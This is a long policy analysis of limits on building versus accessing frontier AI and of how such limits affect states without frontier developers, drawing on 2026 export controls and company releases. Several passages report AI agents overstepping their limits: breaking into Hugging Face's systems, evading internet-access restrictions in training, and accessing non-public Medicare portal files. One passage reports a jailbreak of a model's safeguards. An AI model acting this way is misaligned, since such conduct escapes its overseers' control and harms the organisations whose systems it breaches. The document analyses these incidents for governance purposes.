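# Limits on Building Frontier AI, Limits on Access to It, and the Interests of States Without Frontier Developers

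## What separates a limit on building AI from a limit on access to it?

A few organisations, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems can already write malicious code and give advice on biological weapons, and some researchers fear that later ones will escape human control. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed limits. The firmest are red lines, which are meant to hold without exception, unlike duties to manage or report a risk.

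A building limit restricts what anyone may train or which abilities a system may have, while an access limit restricts who may obtain or use something that already exists, such as a finished model or the chips that run it. The difference has practical consequences for most governments. For example, no company based in Kenya, Switzerland or Japan trains frontier models, so a building limit does not currently restrict any of their companies, but an access limit can affect their hospitals, banks and universities.

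### From chips to users

Building a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, starts with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of chips as a point of control, describes how few firms make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to produce the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors when the study came out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with such chips and rent them out. An export control is a state's rule that certain goods, software or services need a licence to leave its jurisdiction or reach certain buyers. It can apply at any of these handovers, so it can limit access before any model exists.

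Next, the developer trains the model on a huge body of text, images and other data, using software that adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model until its outputs improve. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper rounds of further training follow. Limits on building apply during training and restrict the size of the training run, the methods used, or the abilities of the resulting model.

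Training an AI model produces a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it. This gap is why there are two kinds of limit, one on building and one on access. A frontier training run needs a building full of scarce machines that outsiders can often spot, but nobody can reliably track where copies of the model run.

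A developer can keep a model for its own staff, sell hosted access to it, or publish its weights. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's machines and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor them and cut them off. Publishing the weights makes the model open-weight, which means anyone may download, run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall released weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that nobody can revise the choices made in training once the weights are public. A model's abilities can also leak if thieves steal the weights or rivals train a cheaper model on its outputs. The latter technique, called distillation, passes on some of the model's ability without access to its weights.

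Chips can also be hosted, so that customers rent them by the hour without ever holding them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how the companies that rent them out can keep records, check what customers are doing and refuse service. Hosting gives a provider more control than selling does. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on the justice of American export policy, points out that a chip sold abroad cannot be taken back, whereas a provider can shut off a hosted model at once.

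For example, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American frontier developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

### A test for sorting the rules

A limit on building AI applies even to a developer that trains a system, keeps every copy on its own machines and never lets an outsider use it. A limit on access applies only when a chip, a file of weights or a service passes to another party.

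A cap on training compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run, is the easiest case to classify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid any run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A run of twice that size would break the rule even if the model were never released, so the cap is a limit on building. The draft also aims to preserve access to current, safe AI applications. But it contains export controls on chips as well, so the test has to be applied to each rule separately, since a single treaty can limit both building and access.

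A ban on self-improving systems is also a building limit. Such a system would do AI research and so help make its own successors. Its natural user is the developer, so the imagined lock-up is close to what would actually happen. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats preventing the development of AI that could automate restricted research as a first line of defence. It separately lists measures against the spread of dangerous models, and only these are access limits.

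Because the test sorts rules by what triggers them, a chip export licence counts as a limit on access. It applies when a seller transfers chips to a foreign buyer, and it leaves a developer that already owns enough chips free to train any model. But if the buyer wanted the chips for training, refusing the licence stops a model from being built just as surely as a cap would. For a country hoping to train its own models, the licence therefore works as a building limit that binds that country and not companies in the seller's country.

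A ban on releasing weights doesn't raise this problem, because the developer may still train the model, use it and sell hosted access to it.

The June 2026 order shows that "another party" can include a developer's own employees. It covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, so it would have bound the company even if no customer had ever used the models. It is still an access limit, because its restrictions depended only on who the user was, not on what the company might train. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses at the time that American export law can treat a release to a foreign employee as an export.

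Many AI rules limit neither the building of AI nor access to it. A law against using AI to make sexual images of children, for example, governs conduct, regardless of who built the model or who is entitled to use it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions in its sample address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Most of these governments' domestic prohibitions therefore give little indication of how they would view limits on building or access.

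One common proposal, a rule that developers must test a model before releasing it, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Read literally, the rule limits access, because a developer doesn't have to test a model it never releases. But the tests measure abilities the model gained in training, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake will train with the tests in mind. If the model fails, the company may also train it further.

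A small change in the wording of a testing rule can change whether it limits building AI or access to it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests continuous evaluation of models that developers use only internally. Requiring this would limit building, because the duty would apply even if the model were never released. Twenty-two political leaders called for mandatory testing "before deployment" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Because developers also deploy models internally, that phrase could mean either kind of limit.

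Security rules against the theft of weights are hard to classify under the test for a different reason. They bind even a developer with no outside users, so the first half of the test makes them building limits. But they leave the developer free to train anything, and their purpose is to keep others from getting the weights, which is typical of an access limit. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* complicates the classification further because it calls for security strong enough to stop AI systems from copying their own software off the developer's computers. In that case the rule contains the system itself, and no outside buyer or thief is involved. And if a government forbade training above some capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability) until such security was in place, the security standard would become a condition of building.

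Both awkward cases involve rules that apply when a model is finished and could leave the developer's control. Such a rule can affect training or users' access, and usually affects both to some degree. It seems better to classify these rules as mixed than to assign each to one category and later count it as evidence.

### States without frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A state without frontier developers is any state, rich or poor, in which none is based. Schwab and colleagues use a similar definition for what they call AI middle powers. Their test is whether any developer headquartered in a jurisdiction has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold they take from a Californian statute. France and Canada are their boundary cases because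 Mistral AI and Cohere train and release models there, but both companies fall below the threshold on estimated compute. Any fixed threshold will become outdated as the frontier moves, so a country can join or leave the group without anything changing there.

States without frontier developers include rich countries as well as developing ones. Schwab and colleagues mapped a sample that runs from Kenya, Nigeria and Peru to Germany, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They write that each of these states has to govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". Otherwise their positions differ, and it helps to separate four overlapping ones.

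Many states only use AI, and depend on foreign suppliers for the hosted access they buy or the open-weight models they run. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to this position in September 2026, telling the UN Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

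Other states want to build their own models. In November 2026, a UN scientific panel encouraged them by listing the adaptation of open models and the building of new ones among the routes open to any country, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) calculated that Brazil and Mexico could afford to train a usable model, behind the frontier, on a scale comparable to a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even this modest ambition is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on building. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the cap in their proposed treaty, so a Brazilian or Mexican model of similar scale would probably be illegal under it.

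A third position is to host AI supercomputers. In March 2025 the United States housed about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want a larger share, and a 2024 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes them offering capital and energy in return. Hosting does not make a state a developer, since the machines may belong to a foreign company and serve users anywhere, but it can bring frontier training within the state's borders. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) points out that training, unlike running applications, needs no constant exchange of data with users, so a developer can do it far from home. A cap on training could therefore lose the host a foreign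 developer's business.

The last group is the suppliers. The Netherlands makes lithography machines, Taiwan manufactures chips, South Korea makes memory chips, and countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo mine minerals used in electronics. A limit on building AI would slow the boom they supply. Some of them can also limit access themselves by refusing to sell.

### The hypothesis

A state with no frontier developer has no frontier company to restrict when the world caps training, but it shares in whatever safety the cap brings. An access limit may apply to that state but not to the countries where developers are based. So it would be natural for such states to want tighter limits on building and looser limits on access than the developers' home governments do. Pakistan came close to stating this position at the United Nations in September 2026, when it supported calls to pace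 frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

Governments may not act as neatly as this reasoning suggests. A would-be builder has its own reasons to dislike a cap, and so do hosts and suppliers. Even a state that only uses AI may care more about getting next year's better model than about the risks of making it. Larger powers can also bargain with access. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies, was discussing access to leading American models for "trusted partners" while China offered cheap or free ones. A state that expects to be a trusted partner has less reason to oppose access limits than one that expects to be left out.

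If the hypothesis holds even roughly, the common question of whether wider participation in an AI treaty would make its limits stricter has no single answer. Suppose that fifty more states joined a negotiation, and the resulting agreement set a lower cap on training but allowed freer trade in chips. Someone who mainly fears a system escaping control would probably call the new agreement stricter. Someone who worries about terrorists running powerful models on untracked chips would call it looser, even though both would agree on what the text says.

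## Which limits of each kind exist or have been proposed?

As of late 2026, no country appears to have a law that stops a developer from training a model because it would be too capable. Most limits on building are either requests from people with no power to impose them or promises developers have made about their own conduct. Laws that restrict access do exist, and in June 2026 the United States used one to cut foreigners off from two finished models.

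### Public appeals

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

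To meet that deadline, the organisers suggest more modest steps. By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could announce treaty talks. Either step would only begin negotiations, so neither would yet bind any developer.

The organisers offer ten examples of red lines without endorsing them, and the signatories do not commit to any particular ones. Six of the examples concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. The other four concern what systems can do, and only two of those would prohibit developing anything. One would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The other would ban systems that people could not immediately switch off after losing control of them.

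Both would be building limits, but narrow ones. A company could train a model of any size under them, as long as a person had to approve each round of self-improvement and the off switch worked. The example on weapons of mass destruction is even narrower, because it covers only the deployment of systems that help people make such weapons. Read literally, it would let a company train a model that can design pathogens and keep it in-house.

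A second appeal goes much further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the appeal in October 2025. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

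This statement is purely a limit on building, since it doesn't mention release. Its weakness is that it gives no amount of compute or test result that would mark a system as superintelligent, so a developer planning next year's training run couldn't tell from it whether the run would be legal. It also doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. The compute cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is one attempt to supply the missing number.

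### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Several now publish policies that name capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. Most of these safeguards concern how a company protects or releases a model, but OpenAI's policy also limits development. It requires the company to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of ability in cyberattacks until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls, as the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point out.

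OpenAI wrote this rule, measures its own models against it, and decides when the safeguards are good enough. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cyberattacks. It had paused some internal work on Astra in August while it strengthened its controls, and it began releasing the model, with restrictions, two days after the announcement. So crossing the threshold added conditions to the project without ending it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

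OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, although no law required them to. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then took a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they use outside tools, and promised to resume training only once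 it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses are probably the closest thing so far to a working limit on building frontier AI. They show that a frontier developer can stop a large training run at short notice, which sceptics of a cap might doubt. The companies were also responding to a danger that access limits cannot address, since the agents caused trouble before they were released. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and its competitors were free to keep training.

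### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most important binding law that covers frontier models as such. Its outright bans are rules about conduct, and cover uses such as social scoring. For general-purpose models, the Act imposes duties on the provider instead of banning the model. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft.

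The European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These powers are strong but apply only to models on sale in Europe, so a developer that trained a dangerous model in Texas and never offered it to Europeans would face little risk of penalties under the Act.

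The Act does not forbid anyone to build a model, and by the test of the locked-up model it is mostly a condition on supplying the European market. It still influences training somewhat, because companies know the threshold in advance and few want to give up European customers. It seems fair to class it as mixed, along with the testing rules it resembles.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the most elaborate access limit to date, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. American chip controls had previously covered China and a fairly small number of other countries. The framework required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. How easily a buyer could get the chips depended on the buyer's country.

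CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes three tiers of countries. The first contained 18 close allies, including Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies could buy unlimited chips. The third contained China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under American arms embargoes, whose applications would face a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the second tier, which placed India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen, and included Poland and the Baltic states even though they belong to NATO. CSIS suggests that Washington doubted whether some friendly countries could stop chips from being resold to China.

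Each second-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s (an Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard) up to the end of 2027, which would have cost about $1.25 billion. A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence by notifying the US government, and these did not count towards the country's quota. A company that wanted many more could apply for a special status, which required strict security and the approval of four American departments. This status allowed the company up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could also build in these countries, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one country.

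The framework also controlled model weights, which no American export rule had done before. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with the threshold set at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. CSIS notes that this requirement covered models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips. Open-weight models were exempt, so a company in a second-tier country could have avoided the control by publishing its weights. This exemption seems at odds with the rule's aim of keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, since anyone can download published weights.

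The framework regulated only transfers, but part of its purpose was to limit building in other countries. According to CSIS, the stated aim was to keep the second tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule defined as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The chip quota alone probably wouldn't have achieved this. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best, and a large training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, a country that put its whole quota in one data centre would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. A buyer relying on the small-order exemption would need more than four years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, but only about 17 days to pass the 10<sup>24</sup> cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

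The quota would have become more restrictive over time, because it was a fixed amount of computing power and would have been a shrinking fraction of what an American developer could use. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, and to about 6,400 of the chips it expected by 2027. A country's banks, universities and cloud companies would also have drawn on the same quota as anyone who hoped to train a model.

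The quota and the small-order exemption would have helped some second-tier countries, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. Malaysia had much more to lose. CSIS reports that the country's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, with much of the space going to Chinese companies.

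None of this came into operation. Two days before exporters' compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, told its officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau also promised a formal notice of rescission and, at some later date, a replacement.

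Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), written more than a year after the announcement, refers only to a policy of non-enforcement. The difference has little practical effect on exporters today. The withdrawal left chip exports under the older system, in which the need for a licence depends on the destination. That system still controls exports to China but sets no national quotas for buyers in Switzerland or Poland.

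### Restricted releases in 2026

Companies introduced the next important access limits, which applied to models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers got similar tools.

The US government soon became involved in choosing the users. The White House rejected a plan to add roughly 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns, and some also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced it would add about 150 organisations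 in more than 15 countries.

According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose participants that met security requirements and maintained software whose failure could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not list nationality as a criterion, but a small country's power company would have trouble meeting a standard based on harm at that scale, even if it badly needed the help.

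OpenAI restricted its releases too. In late June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and gave the authorities their details. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objecting to "the government picking the customers". The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses advanced requests related to hacking, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions. This kind of restriction is much milder than withholding the whole model, because most foreign users can still use most of it.

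None of these restrictions limited what the companies could train next. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that government intervention just before a release does nothing to slow frontier development. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a restricted release gives defenders a head start of perhaps a year.

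### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led it to switch both off. He threatened civil and criminal penalties for giving foreigners access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

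The government's concern began with a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not a dangerous failure, because the company's tests found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

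Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

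It is also doubtful that the government had the power to do this. Export law covers the transfer of goods, software and technology, but someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. A bill to let the bureau control remote access was before Congress at the time, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

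The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company can use distillation to extract some of the technology from the answers it buys. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

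The order was unusual in its process as well as its legal theory. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The diffusion framework had given companies four months to prepare, but Anthropic had to comply immediately with the directive, which it received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

### How foreign users and governments fared

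Citizens and lawful residents of the United States were formally allowed to keep using the models, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time.

The US government favored American organizations when it restored access to Mythos 5. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use the model again. Reuters reported that the permission also covered employees of these organizations, and of Anthropic, who were not US citizens. The French government still could not use the model, even though a French engineer at an approved American bank could. Nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen the organizations.

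The government withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return on the same terms. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for more American and foreign partners.

The best-documented case of a foreign public body losing access is that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At the start of June, it was about to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After the directive, it learned that it could no longer get access. But some American participants kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The directive didn't explicitly mention that version, so Anthropic may have been more cautious with ENISA than the directive required.

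EU officials then raised the matter with the White House. On 1 July a Commission spokesperson said that the EU still hoped to get access to Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). ENISA eventually got Mythos 5, and MLex reports that it also received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. But the EU is a rich ally with a large market, and a poorer government would have had much less to bargain with.

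Britain's AI Security Institute fared better in one respect, since it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence about what these models can do. That would harm the United States as well as its allies.

### Who wrote the rules

| Rule | Kind | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
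| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Mostly limits on use; two examples limit building | Nobody yet | Not defined | None |
| Superintelligence statement | Building | Nobody yet | "Superintelligence", with no measure | None |
| OpenAI's critical cyber threshold | Building | OpenAI | The company's own assessment | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mixed | Companies supplying the EU | 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the heaviest duties | Fines and recall |
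| AI Diffusion Framework | Access | Exporters of chips and closed weights | Destination, quantity and 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| Older chip controls | Access | Exporters of chips | Mainly destination | Licences, in force |
| Project Glasswing | Access | Would-be users | Anthropic's selection | The company's own terms |
| June 2026 directive | Access | Anthropic | The user's nationality | Penalties; withdrawn after 18 days |

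The United States made all the binding rules on access, and it didn't need the agreement of the countries they affected. It can do this because so many of the chips and models come from American companies. No government can limit frontier development alone in the same way, because if the United States limited training at home, Chinese developers could continue. A limit on building therefore needs at least two governments that distrust each other to accept it together.

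The EU is the main exception to this pattern. None of its members has a frontier developer, but it has written binding duties for companies that build frontier models elsewhere. It could do this because those companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. If Kenya or Peru copied the AI Act, a developer might stop offering its models there rather than comply.

To loosen the limits on access, most states without frontier developers would therefore have to persuade one government and a few companies to relax restrictions that have already changed several times in two years. To tighten the limits on building, they would need the United States and China to adopt a kind of rule that neither country has.

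## What would a state without frontier developers gain and lose from each kind?

Whether a state without frontier developers would want those changes depends on what it would gain and lose from each kind of limit. The basic argument for wanting them is that the dangers of frontier AI cross borders more easily than the profits do. If a model escaped its developer's control or helped someone release a pathogen, people in Peru could die as easily as people in California, but a cap on training would cost Peru almost no revenue.

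Peru could lose a good deal more from a limit on access. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises developing countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt AI to local conditions, for instance by building on open-weight models such as Llama or Qwen. Both steps require a supplier that is willing and allowed to provide the model.

### Why poorer states may have more to fear

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that poorer countries are more exposed than rich ones. It defines highly capable AI as systems, expected within five to ten years, that match or beat people at economically valuable mental work.

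They give six reasons for concern. AI could replace the cheap labour that many poorer countries' exports depend on, leading foreign companies to move call centres, and later factories, back home. It could make armed conflicts deadlier. It could help repressive governments watch and silence their opponents. It could manipulate people, especially where they have little schooling and, according to surveys, trust the technology highly. Models trained mostly on Western material could displace other cultures. Systems that pursue goals nobody intended could kill very many people, possibly everyone.

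Only some of these reasons support a limit on building. The last clearly does, since a system that escapes control is dangerous even if its developer never sold it. The loss of export work also does, at least for a while. If an American company replaces its Kenyan call centre with AI, restricting what Kenyans can buy will not bring the jobs back, but a cap on training might postpone the loss.

The argument about armed conflict better supports limits on access. Armed groups in poor countries rarely have the expertise or the computers to develop AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues argue that such groups could still get them from foreign backers or smugglers, or convert commercial products, and that prices will fall as they did for drones. They cite Sudan's civil war, in which fighters have allegedly received drones and other arms from the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Russia. An access limit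 could help, but only if it also bound the governments that supply such weapons.

Repression is a different problem because the government itself would be the buyer. Limiting its access to surveillance tools might protect its citizens, but its diplomats are unlikely to ask for such a limit. A country's people and its government can therefore have opposite interests in the same rule, and only the government takes part in the negotiations.

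The cultural argument doesn't favour either kind of limit. A smaller model trained on the same Western text would have much the same bias, and Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local material can do much to correct it.

They also explain why domestic rules alone can't protect a poorer country. Users can get around a national block on a foreign service, and the data centres that run it may be outside the government's jurisdiction. At the end of 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how people in its own country were using AI. They conclude that these governments should try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it.

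Their recommendations are milder than this reasoning might suggest. They propose expert study groups, national policies that cover highly capable AI, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments, but they don't call for a cap on training. They also give no probabilities for the six harms and don't weigh them against AI's possible benefits for the same countries. The paper therefore gives poorer states a reason to care about the building of frontier AI without showing that a cap would leave them better off.

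### The Medicare portal

A developer's own activity can harm a state that has no frontier developer, as a recent case in Australia shows. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending.

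OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email a day later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said when he announced the breach later that month that his government had expressed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman.

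The damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's own defences were also at fault, since the portal was outdated and the government hadn't noticed the intrusion.

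No limit on customers' access would have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the agent itself. A rule on how developers contain and monitor their agents might have prevented it. A cap on the size of training runs would have helped only if it had stopped OpenAI from training a model that could do this, and many proposed caps would still allow quite capable models. So the case supports some duties on developers more strongly than it supports a cap.

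It also shows why Australia might want looser access at the same time. A government whose old systems are open to foreign agents has more use for the best tools for finding security flaws, and Anthropic and the US government were rationing those tools that summer.

### A worked example

The numbers in the table below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. They only illustrate how the argument works.

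Suppose that under a building limit, a user state, meaning one with no frontier developer, would avoid harm worth 5 and lose 2 in delayed benefits. Under an access limit, it would avoid harm from misuse worth 1 and lose 4 in use. The developers' home state faces the same danger from building, so it would also avoid harm worth 5 under a building limit. But it would lose 8, because its companies would give up revenue and its armed forces might lose a technical lead. Under an access limit, it would avoid harm worth 3 by keeping models and chips from its rivals, and lose 1 in sales.

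| Illustration, made-up units | Building limit | Access limit | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| User state | 5 − 2 = +3 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Tight on building, loose on access |
| Developers' home state | 5 − 8 = −3 | 3 − 1 = +2 | Loose on building, tight on access |
| User state, if delay costs it 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Loose on both |
| User state, if access limits avert 6 | 5 − 2 = +3 | 6 − 4 = +2 | Tight on both |

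A state fits the hypothesis when two conditions hold. The harm that a building limit averts must be greater than what the limit costs the state, and the harm that an access limit averts must be smaller than what that limit costs it. If *H* is the harm averted, *C* is the cost, and the small letters stand for building and access, the conditions are:

*H*<sub>b</sub> > *C*<sub>b</sub>

*H*<sub>a</sub> < *C*<sub>a</sub>

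Having no frontier developer doesn't guarantee either of these. It removes a large item from *C*<sub>b</sub>, the revenue a developer would lose, but *C*<sub>b</sub> still includes the delayed benefits. For suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, it also includes lost orders. In the third row, changing only the cost of delay turns a supporter of the cap into an opponent.

The fourth row describes a state that expects to be a target. If terrorists or criminals using powerful models would do it a lot of damage, it may accept restrictions on its own hospitals and universities in return for keeping those models scarce.

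Other single changes have the same effects. If half the world's developers ignored a cap, so that it averted harm worth only 1, the user state would stop supporting it. If an access limit exempted the user state, the state's loss might fall from 4 to nearly nothing, and it would have little reason to object. The allies in the first tier of the AI Diffusion Framework would have been in roughly this position.

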